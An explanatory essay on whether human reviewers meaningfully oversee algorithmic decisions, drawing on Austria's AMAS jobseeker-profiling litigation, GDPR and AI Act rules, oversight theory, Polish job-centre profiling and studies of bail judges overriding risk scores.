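Marta's office resembles Austria's public employment service, the AMS, which began developing a statistical model called AMAS in 2016. The model estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, career history, length of unemployment and the state of the regional labour market. It then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

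The AMS wanted to concentrate its support on the medium group. According to Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, it reasoned that people with high prospects would probably find work without help, and people with low prospects would probably not find it even with help. The low group would still have had access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

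Advisers were to make the final decision. The AMS told them to treat the result as a starting point for a conversation, and to record any disagreement a jobseeker had with their assessment. Advisers had plenty to add, because AMAS had no data on motivation, debts, addiction or housing, and recorded education at only three levels, from compulsory schooling to a school-leaving certificate.

A pilot began at the end of 2018, and the AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the tool from the planned start date unless the AMS could find a suitable legal basis. The authority thought this kind of profiling needed a specific law. It also gave little weight to the advisers' final say, which existed only in internal guidelines that nobody outside the AMS could enforce. It argued that, with shorter appointments,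 advisers might routinely adopt the score.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement, and the AMS had clearly assigned the decision to its advisers. Advisers might still copy the score, but the court treated that as a question of whether the AMS enforced its own rules, which it considered outside the case.

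Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) overturned this ruling. It had waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks after it. The judges reasoned that if the score largely determined a jobseeker's group, the score was itself the decision, even though an adviser had the final say. The same reasoning had applied to Schufa's score, where the bank had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but the score could still be decisive.

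The answer mattered because the law governing the AMS contained no provision allowing automated decisions of this kind. The judges could not give one because the lower court had never established how advisers would use AMAS or how much weight other information would carry, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco say the judgment classified AMAS as an automated decision, but the judges left that question open.

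On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, the main reason was that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the algorithm using additional information. PPC Land adds that advisers could see an explanation of each classification and ask a local AMAS specialist to check a doubtful one, that the software could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and that the AMS could track corrections and step in if an adviser routinely accepted the result. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court found "no indications" that AMS advisers would treat the score as decisive.

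The AMS won in court too late to save the project. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban covered storing the data as well as using them, so the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, weeks before the first ruling in its favour. This destroyed nearly all of a development worth about 2.5 million euros. The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival and said that today one would probably use AI instead of the regression calculations used then.

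### Evidence about a tool that never went into national use

The 2025 ruling is based on what the AMS told its advisers and allowed them to do. Nobody could observe how advisers across Austria used AMAS, because it was never introduced nationwide. The pilot would have been the best substitute if the AMS had recorded how often advisers changed a result. PPC Land's account of the ruling mentions the tracking system but gives no correction rate. The AMS probably deleted any such records with the rest of the data. PPC Land also reports that the AMS kept a voluntary pilot running during the dispute, but this is hard to reconcile with Kopf's statement that the AMS had to delete everything.

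A correction rate would also have been difficult to interpret, because the same rate could occur whether the score changed few decisions or many. Suppose advisers in the pilot moved 50 of 1,000 jobseekers (5 per cent) to a different group, which looks like rubber-stamping. If advisers who had never seen the score would have disagreed with it in only 60 cases, the score changed very little. If they would have disagreed in 300 cases, the score seems to have changed about 250 decisions, and it would be hard to deny that advisers drew strongly on it.

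To tell them apart, the AMS would have had to hide the score from some randomly chosen advisers and compare their decisions with the others'. It could have done this during the pilot at little cost. It could also have given advisers invented jobseekers to classify, although people may take less care when nobody's training depends on the answer. Neither test would fully predict how advisers would use the score nationally. The regulator was worried about routine and short appointments, and most pilots end before a routine forms.

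So the court could not have known how decisive AMAS would be. It was reasonable to judge the plan, because waiting for results from national use would have exposed jobseekers to a system that might be unlawful. But "no indications" is weak evidence when so few people had used the tool. The data protection authority might have done better in 2020 to allow a limited rollout on condition that the AMS published its correction rates and ran the comparison. Jobseekers would have had some protection, and Austria would have learned something from the 2.5 million euros it spent.

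Uber lost its case because it had already made decisions about drivers and could not show what its staff had contributed to them, whereas the AMS had careful plans and almost no decisions to check them against. An organisation with good paperwork may therefore find it easier to satisfy a court before it starts making decisions than afterwards.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This is close to the question in SCHUFA, but the UK definition concerns the decision as a whole. The 2023 judgment does not bind British courts,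 and they need not treat the score as a decision in its own right.

The consequences are also milder. A UK organisation may now generally let software decide alone, as long as the organisation informs the person affected, hears their side, and lets them contest the result and ask for human intervention. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data such as health. That rule would cover a British copy of AMAS that decided alone, because the model used data on health impairments. For most other decisions, an organisation has less reason to pretend that a person reviews them, because it has less to lose by admitting that nobody does. This is an underrated advantage of the British approach, though people lose the protection of a general ban.

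The Act also lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Clear rules would help employers, but a minister could use this power to declare a weak form of review good enough.

For now, the most useful test is in AI guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, wrote under the old law. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it together with other information. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This last part matters most because it concerns what reviewers do. It also lets reviewers agree routinely because the system is right, provided they can give their reasons.

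The EU may loosen its own rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which software may decide alone. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could make the same decision. The Datenschutzbehörde, the Austrian regulator that banned AMAS, pointed out in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025) that the proposed package went well beyond technical adjustments. It expected negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament to take at least two to three years, which would keep the current wording in force until late 2027 or longer.

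### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem of "solely" because its rules on human oversight cover high-risk AI systems even if a person makes every decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about access to essential public benefits and services. A system that only does preparatory work for a human decision can be exempt, but never if it profiles people. The software at Marta's office would therefore probably fall under the Act, as long as it counts as AI. A regression model such as AMAS might not count as AI.

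Article 14 concerns the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
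- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The Act requires two competent people to each confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. Both people must also have the necessary training and authority, which is a sensible requirement after the Uber case.

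Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Marta's office would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell Marta that it was using the system. It would also have to monitor the system and, if the system posed a risk, suspend its use and alert the provider. Under a separate article, Marta could ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affected her, even though her adviser had made it. This partly fills the gap in the GDPR, which ties its right to an explanation to automated decisions.

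Neither article puts a duty on Marta's adviser personally. The provider must build a system that the adviser can override, and the office must choose someone able to override it. An office that developed its own tool, as the AMS did, would have both sets of duties.

Companies that breach these duties risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, although each country decides how far this applies to public bodies such as an employment office. McClune (2026) is therefore too harsh in complaining, in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says how anyone will enforce the rules. McClune also complains that nobody says how companies should comply or who the human is supposed to be, and is right that much remains open. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases.

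These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

### Can a reviewer with almost no influence satisfy these laws?

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort human roles by how much a person can affect the computation, from someone who can only stop it to someone who works with it throughout. They accept that, under the GDPR and the AI Act, the words "meaningful" and "effective" rule out a person with no influence, but they object that neither law specifies an arrangement that would be enough. Because both laws concentrate on the end of the process, a company could place someone there who sees only a probability and cannot tell whether it is wrong or discriminatory,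 yet is supposed to protect people's fundamental rights.

The courts have been stricter than this suggests. They treated Schufa's credit score as an automated decision even though a bank made the lending decision, and Uber's account closures as automated even though two people reviewed them. Chiodo and colleagues also read SCHUFA too narrowly. They explain the result by saying that the lender's reviewer considered no other relevant data, but the CJEU relied on how regularly a low score led to refusal. On their reading, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having staff also look at a payslip, whereas under the CJEU's reasoning it would have to start lending to some people with low scores.

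The paper also describes the guidelines on meaningful oversight as a response to SCHUFA, although the document it cites dates from February 2018, almost six years earlier. The correct order of events helps the paper's argument. Regulators had been asking for meaningful oversight for years, and Uber still relied on reviewers whose contribution it could not demonstrate.

The objection is much stronger about proof, because the law forbids powerless reviewers but has no dependable way of finding them. The AI Act requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but sets no test of whether anyone does. The Austrian court accepted instructions, training and controls as evidence of real authority. An office could have all of these and still employ an adviser who has five minutes per jobseeker and almost always agrees with the score. That adviser's role would probably fail the SCHUFA test,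 but this would come to light only if a regulator or a court asked for the figures.

Chiodo and colleagues would require companies to involve people earlier and more often. A credit system, for example, could prompt an employee to decide whether the applicant's postcode is relevant, or what should replace a missing credit history. If the software had prompted Marta's adviser to confirm her care duties before it calculated anything, the adviser could have entered her mother's move to the nursing home, and the score would have been based on the right facts. Letting the adviser overrule the finished score is less useful, because the adviser has to guess how much the old entry lowered it. But each question takes time, and an adviser in a hurry can confirm an outdated entry as easily as approve a bad recommendation. A law that required earlier involvement would still need evidence of how advisers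 answer.

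## What a reviewer can change

A reviewer has power over something if a different choice by the reviewer would change it. By this measure, Marta's adviser has power over the decision about her. The adviser probably has none over the 30 per cent threshold, the model that produced Marta's score of 22, or whether the office uses the system.

### The decision, the threshold, the model and the system

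If the adviser gives Marta a course, the next jobseeker with a score of 22 still gets the recommendation "no course", and someone has to override it again. A manager who lowered the threshold to 20 would change the recommendation for everyone with a score between 20 and 30. Most reviewers, like the adviser, can only override individual recommendations. Baum and Laux describe one exception, a clinician overseeing a warning system in intensive care, who can change a patient's priority, adjust the level at which alarms go off, and report a pattern of missed cases to the system's provider.

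A person can have power over the process without having power over any single decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The braking happens too fast for the driver to step in, but someone who can set the brake's sensitivity beforehand influences every emergency stop.

A threshold expresses how bad one kind of mistake is compared with another. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives the rule for automated hiring. The employer should hire when the probability that a candidate is suitable is at least

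cost of a bad hire ÷ (cost of a bad hire + cost of rejecting a good candidate).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If hiring a bad candidate is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, it is 75 per cent. An office that funds every course with at least a 30 per cent chance of helping treats a missed opportunity as a little over twice as bad as a wasted place.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers should normally have to justify such an imbalance and disclose enough about the system's design for the public or an oversight body to judge it. Marta's adviser can't do this for the office. The adviser can explain why Marta should be an exception, but may not know why the threshold is 30.

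### Three ways to involve a person

Chiodo and colleagues measure a person's power by the choices that the software leaves open. They explain their three set-ups with a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner shows one route. The driver can take it or ignore it.
- In *endpoint action*, the planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
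- In *involved interaction*, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may end up suggesting a train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

The exact definitions come from computability theory, the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues put the person in the oracle's place. They call a question a "real query" if the computation can branch at that point and still reach more than one final output. Halting without any output doesn't count as an output, so someone who can only say "continue" or "stop" never answers a real query.

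Trivial monitoring therefore involves no real queries. The machine computes a total function, which has one fixed output for every input, and the person can only prevent that output from appearing. Endpoint action and involved interaction are both reductions, which are ways of solving one problem with the help of answers to another. In endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and gives the answer as its output, which is a many-one reduction. In involved interaction, it makes more than one, possibly with no limit set in advance, which is a Turing reduction.

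Computer scientists usually call the many-one reduction the stronger of the two because it demands more from the oracle. Chiodo and colleagues instead treat an office's staff as fixed and ask which set-up lets those people solve the most problems. They conclude that involved interaction does, because a person who comes in only at the end must be able to finish the job alone. They also think involved interaction makes responsibility harder to trace.

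Asking more questions doesn't always add as much as it seems to. In theory, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 (2^20) options. Chiodo and colleagues admit that nobody could use such a list, so the mathematics alone isn't enough to determine which set-up suits a person.

### A bail judge and a claims reviewer

A bail judge who sees a risk score is an example of endpoint action. The tool has finished its calculation, and the judge hears the case and makes one choice. The judge cannot have the score recalculated without an old charge that seems irrelevant, but still decides whether someone goes to jail. A clerk who spends all day answering the software's prompts about details that move a score by a point or two has an involved interaction and far less power. The classification is based on how many choices people make, and does not measure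 how much those choices matter or how well people make them. On how well people choose, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, mentions a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

A doctor's role in reviewing insurance claims depends on what happens when the doctor refuses to sign a denial. If the insurer then pays the claim, the doctor could choose between two outputs, which is endpoint action. If the claim goes back into the queue until another doctor signs the denial, the first doctor has only stopped the process, which is trivial monitoring.

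By this definition, it doesn't matter that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, as long as they could have chosen to pay. Chiodo and colleagues don't apply it so strictly. They class the bank in the SCHUFA case as trivial monitoring, because a machine could have followed the score just as well as its staff did. But the staff could presumably have approved the loan, so by the strict definition their query was real. The looser reading is more useful, because the power to change a decision doesn't protect people if reviewers never use it.

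### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an explanation for why people leave such options unused. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project and the boss can always overrule it. But a boss who knows little about the possible projects might pick a worse one, and so approves the proposal unless the two want very different things. The subordinate then controls the decision without having the right to make it.

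Suppose the boss learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project they like best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate's favourite is chosen, which happens in (1 − E) × e of cases. With E at 0.2 and e at 0.9, the boss makes the actual decision in 20 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 72 per cent. In the other 8 per cent, neither is informed and they do nothing.

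The model also shows how much the boss gains by investigating. If the boss's favourite project earns a profit of B, and the subordinate's favourite brings the boss a share α of that on average, the boss's expected gain from becoming informed is (1 − αe) × B. This gain shrinks as the subordinate's proposals get better. It is 28 per cent of B if α is 0.8 and e is 0.9, but only 5 per cent if α is 0.95 and the subordinate is always informed (e = 1).

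When an algorithm makes a recommendation, the reviewer is in the boss's position and the software is in the subordinate's. An adviser who has only a score and five minutes may have good reason to follow the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also make a boss more likely to accept a subordinate's proposal. They give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before receiving it.

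The comparison doesn't hold for initiative. Human subordinates in the model work harder when the boss interferes less, so an overloaded boss gets something in return for the lost control. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run firm overloads its bosses to some extent. But an algorithm doesn't work harder when Marta's adviser is busy, so an office that overloads its advisers reduces their control without gaining any initiative. The algorithm also has no wishes of its own, so the control that advisers lose passes to the people who chose the model and its threshold.

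This qualifies a claim by Tschiatschek and colleagues that a commissioning body has no control over the values its system realises if nothing constrains the reviewers. The claim is correct about formal authority, since such reviewers could ignore every recommendation. In practice, the commissioning body may still control most of the results, because the reviewers know too little to disagree.

How often a boss overrules subordinates can be a misleading measure of real authority because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. Something similar can happen with software. If managers know that advisers will never refuse a course to a carer, they may build an exception for carers into the rule. Advisers will then override the software less often, even though their resistance changed it.

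### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They regard a person's oversight as effective only if that person has information, options that work, a clear head and the will to use them.

*Causal power* means the person can make a relevant difference. A stop button that doesn't work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and so is the right to object in an office that ignores objections. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what is going wrong and which action would help. *Self-control* means being able to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can destroy it, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the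 job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, one of the failures that Chiodo and colleagues examine, shows why the conditions all have to hold at once. The alarm system, which did not use AI, sent the message "fire" without an exact location to an employee working unsupervised on his third day. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who didn't answer, instead of the fire brigade. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the system had detected the fire. The employee had a phone and, as far as anyone knows, good intentions. But he didn't know where the fire was, and Chiodo and colleagues think he also lacked the courage to go over his manager's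 head.

Losing one condition may weaken another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. This doesn't show that they actually knew less.

Employers influence a reviewer's intentions too. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring while inviting only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager will fail at one of the two tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the work more motivating and satisfying, but notes that this may not stop someone with bad intentions.

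Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since this varies with the task. A regulator therefore can't use their conditions to decide whether five minutes per jobseeker is enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a particular reviewer's job, especially when the reviewer's formal rights look generous.

### When only overrides need a reason

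Suppose Marta's adviser sees 40 jobseekers a week and must write a ten-minute report on every override. The adviser keeps the formal authority to override, but overriding eight recommendations would take an extra 80 minutes, while following all 40 would take no extra time. Sterz and colleagues expect some reviewers to let a recommendation stand because they think they couldn't explain an override well enough. Such requirements do not always deter people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) refers to evidence that reviewers departed from wrong risk scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

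Rules can also make a recommendation too easy to ignore, as they did in Virginia. Judges there had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the range in the state's guidelines. When the state added a tool that recommended alternative punishment for low-risk defendants, it widened the range to include that punishment. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) explains, a judge could then comply with the guidelines whether or not they followed the recommendation. The recommendation appeared as a ticked box on the cover sheet, and judges had to look through worksheets to find the score behind it.

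*Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that a decision should include reasons for both the recommendation and the judge's use of discretion. It concedes that people can use required reasons to rationalise a decision as easily as to test it, particularly if they write them afterwards for someone whose expectations they know. A quicker option for Marta's office would be to pick eight of the 40 cases at random and ask for reasons in those, whatever the adviser decided. This would take the same 80 minutes and would not penalise overrides.

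### When the software selects the cases

Now suppose the office receives 1,000 applications, and the software approves 700 by itself and sends the other 300 to advisers as proposed refusals. The advisers can reverse a wrong refusal, but they never see the applications that the software approved. However good their judgement is, they can only increase the number of courses the office pays for. If they override 30 refusals, the office pays for 730 courses instead of 700.

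Software can still help reviewers by narrowing down the cases or answers they consider. Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers understand cases better when they have fewer of them, for example because a tool has set aside the job applicants whom the system clearly treated fairly. They also describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The software decides if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, accuracy was higher when the person had to stay within the set. This restriction reduces the reviewer's power, and in up to 5 per cent of cases the set doesn't contain the right answer.

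What a reviewer can change depends heavily on how well the system selects cases for review. In April 2025 two men allegedly got firearms past the AI security scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff do a second check on people the scanners flag. Early reports suggested human error in the second check. Chiodo and colleagues think that many false alarms may have tired the staff and destroyed their trust in the scanner.

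Software can also select the cases in which it gives advice, while a person decides all of them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* proposes sending a recommendation only where people's unaided decisions are wrong so often that advising the opposite can only help. The frequency of the advice may also change how people respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds to recommendations only if more than a certain share of earlier cases came with one. It also considers alert fatigue, in which too many recommendations make people less responsive. Both are assumptions about judges' behavior, but if either is right, a court could change how closely its judges follow an algorithm by changing how often it advises them, without limiting their right to override it.

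### When overrides retrain the model

If the office retrains its software every year on the advisers' final decisions, an adviser who gives Marta a course also adds an example to next year's training data. One example in 10,000 changes almost nothing. But if most advisers in the city approve courses for carers, the new version may also recommend these courses in rural districts, where advisers would have refused them. The city's advisers would then have changed the system together, perhaps without knowing that their decisions were used to train it.

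Baum and Laux note that how a person's role is classified depends on where the process begins and ends. Within Marta's case, the adviser makes one choice at the end. Over ten years, the software makes recommendations, the advisers respond and the software changes, which looks like involved interaction. But Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because the person can follow the intermediate steps and steer, and these advisers can do neither. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the advisers have causal power over the model but no epistemic access to it.

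The people who retrain the model also decide how to interpret overrides. If they treat every override as a corrected prediction, an adviser's decision to approve the course because Marta's prospects are poor will train the model to predict that people like her find work easily. The office could prevent this by asking all advisers for their reasons, including those who don't override.

### Discretion in unexpected places

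People other than advisers also have discretion. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, argue that automation moves discretion to wherever people remain uncertain about how the algorithm works or applies. They build on the work of the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state monopoly's factories, where rules covered almost everything except breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely decide how and when to do it, which gave them power over the factory that no rule had granted.

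A housing system for homeless people in Los Angeles, which the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied, fits this idea well. Applicants answered a survey, one algorithm ranked them by need, and another matched them with available housing. The system was meant to take the choice away from officials, but staff at different agencies recorded the answers differently, and their view of an applicant's attitude affected what they wrote. In Marta's office, the person who fills in the box for care duties may likewise affect her score more than her adviser can later, and a count of overrides would not include that influence.

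Pääkkönen and colleagues also discuss a study by the sociologist Angèle Christin, in which American judges ignored, manipulated or openly criticised risk scores. There was no legal precedent for treating such a score as evidence, and the judges had the standing to decide what it meant. If this explanation is right, judges may have less freedom as precedents accumulate.

The argument is weaker for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Software checks their work, and they can't overrule a rejection, so they swap tips about which answers the software will accept. Pääkkönen and colleagues count this as discretion, though they acknowledge that the platform has shifted this burden onto the workers. Uncertainty gives people power only if others depend on them to resolve it, as Crozier's factories depended on their mechanics. A platform depends less on any one crowdworker because it can usually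 find another.

Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest that a system could record who entered each piece of data, though the idea is untested. Marta's office could then check whether some staff record care duties far more often than colleagues who see similar jobseekers.

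## How reviewers use the power to override

### Polish job centres: an advisory score that clerks rarely changed

Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used a tool much like the one in Marta's office. The software took eight facts about a jobseeker from the centre's records, such as age and education, and a clerk entered the answers to 16 more questions. Each answer was worth up to 8 points, and the points determined which of three profiles the software recommended. Profile II gave access to the widest range of help. Profile III, which covered about a third of jobseekers, ruled out almost all help, and jobseekers had no right of appeal. Officially the recommendation was only advice, and the clerk could choose a different profile.

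Polish clerks changed the algorithm's recommendation in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry report cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Each clerk had an average of 234 jobseekers and so made an average of one or two changes, though about half of the clerks had never made any. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share of corrections at "below 4 per cent", probably because they draw on later data.

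Polish job centre clerks followed the profiling tool even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. To change a profile, a clerk had to type a justification, and a message warned that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could then check. Clerks also had little time to write a justification, since 69 per cent of the interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less.

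Clerks found it easier to change the answers than to override the algorithm openly. The ministry advised them not to show jobseekers the list of possible answers, so the clerk decided which box came closest to what the person had said. The list of obstacles to finding work had no box for homelessness. One clerk ticked "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor "self-presentation" if it seemed to be hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person was placed in profile III whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, gives such workarounds as part of the reason clerks who were critical of the algorithm so rarely overrode it openly. The official override figure therefore understates the clerks' influence by an unknown amount.

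*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal researcher Jędrzej Niklas for the Berlin institute HIIG, describes three ways in which clerks used the tool. Many let the computer decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, which is roughly how an advisory tool is meant to be used. Still others adjusted the profile to match what the jobseeker expected, so the score had little influence.

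No one can say whether the clerks' changes made decisions more accurate, because the profile was not a forecast. The ministry set the points so that fixed proportions of jobseekers would fall into each profile, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. A clerk who moved someone from profile III to profile II was disagreeing about who should get help, and no later event could show whether the change was correct. The government withdrew the tool in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, listed the personal data the tool used.

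### Following too readily and refusing too readily

The usual explanation for override rates as low as Poland's is automation bias, in which reviewers stop looking for reasons to disagree with the software. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person. They may disregard software after seeing it make one mistake, yet forgive a colleague who makes the same mistake repeatedly.

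How often people use or follow a tool doesn't show whether they have automation bias or an aversion to algorithms. A Polish clerk who thought the profile was nonsense but let it stand to avoid the paperwork did not have automation bias. Doctors in a study of AI stethoscopes often left the device unused, but they may have had practical reasons, since Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* mentions problems with fitting it into their routine. When doctors used it as intended, they detected heart conditions faster and more often.

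Both tendencies can occur in one office, and even in one person. Marta's adviser may accept the score for a welder or a dental nurse without questioning it, because he knows little about those jobs. But he has placed bookkeepers for twenty years, so he ignores their scores, even when they are right. His colleague may do the opposite. The office's override rate is an average, so it doesn't show these differences.

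Advisers can override as many recommendations as the software gets wrong and still make the results worse. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and the advisers override 10. If only one override corrects a wrong recommendation, the advisers have let nine wrong ones through and reversed nine good ones. The office then makes 18 mistakes instead of the 10 the software would have made alone. The matching totals could falsely reassure a manager, who would need to know which recommendations were wrong to discover the problem. For many decisions, that information doesn't exist.

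### The outcome nobody sees

A court can see how the defendants it releases behave, but not how the ones it detains would have behaved. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases have an outcome (a "label"). Marta's office has the same problem with the jobseekers it refuses.

Outcomes are missing for the defendants a judge detains. These are the people who seem most dangerous, so released defendants probably behave better than the detained ones would have. Testing the software only on released defendants will therefore make it look better than it is, because the judge has already removed many of the cases it would have got wrong.

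One cautious response is to calculate the results twice, assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released and then that every one would have caused trouble. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried this for the bail judges of a large American city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on the assumption. That range was too wide to be useful, so they looked for a better method.

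### Bail judges: 18 per cent overrides, mostly for the worse

*Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in the courts, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether judges are right to ignore the tools. A 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* addresses this question directly.

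The data in the 2023 working paper cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The software recommended detention only if the new-arrest score was 6, which applied to about 16 per cent of cases. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

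A judge may override the software because they are stricter or more lenient than it is, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. Only the second reason concerns accuracy. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing judges with the software at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the software had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the software only in strictness then gets the same result, so any difference comes from releasing different people.

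This still requires the missing outcomes, since the software would have released some people whom the judge detained. The researchers made use of the fact that the court assigned judges to shifts in a way that was close to random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Take everyone below a certain score. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of them, and 14 per cent of those released miss court or get arrested. Another releases 90 per cent and has a rate of 15 per cent. Continuing the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 16 per cent, which is an estimate for the software, because it would have released everyone below that score. If a third judge releases the same number of people by their own choice and 18 per cent get into trouble, that judge's discretion has cost 2 percentage points. (These figures are invented, and the real calculation uses many judges and cut-offs.)

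The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software would have done, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The result depends on what the judges were trying to do. If a judge releases a risky defendant because she has three children at home, the study counts this as poor prediction, though many people would call it mercy. The researchers reply that the law in that city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the results were similar for particular offences and groups of defendants. This is a good reply about the judges' legal duty, but it doesn't rule out that some judges had other aims. The method would be much harder to apply in an employment office, where the aims are less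 clear.

The study can show that about six of the 62 judges added something, but its estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify those six reliably. A court that let only the best judges override, and made the rest follow the software, could easily choose the wrong ones.

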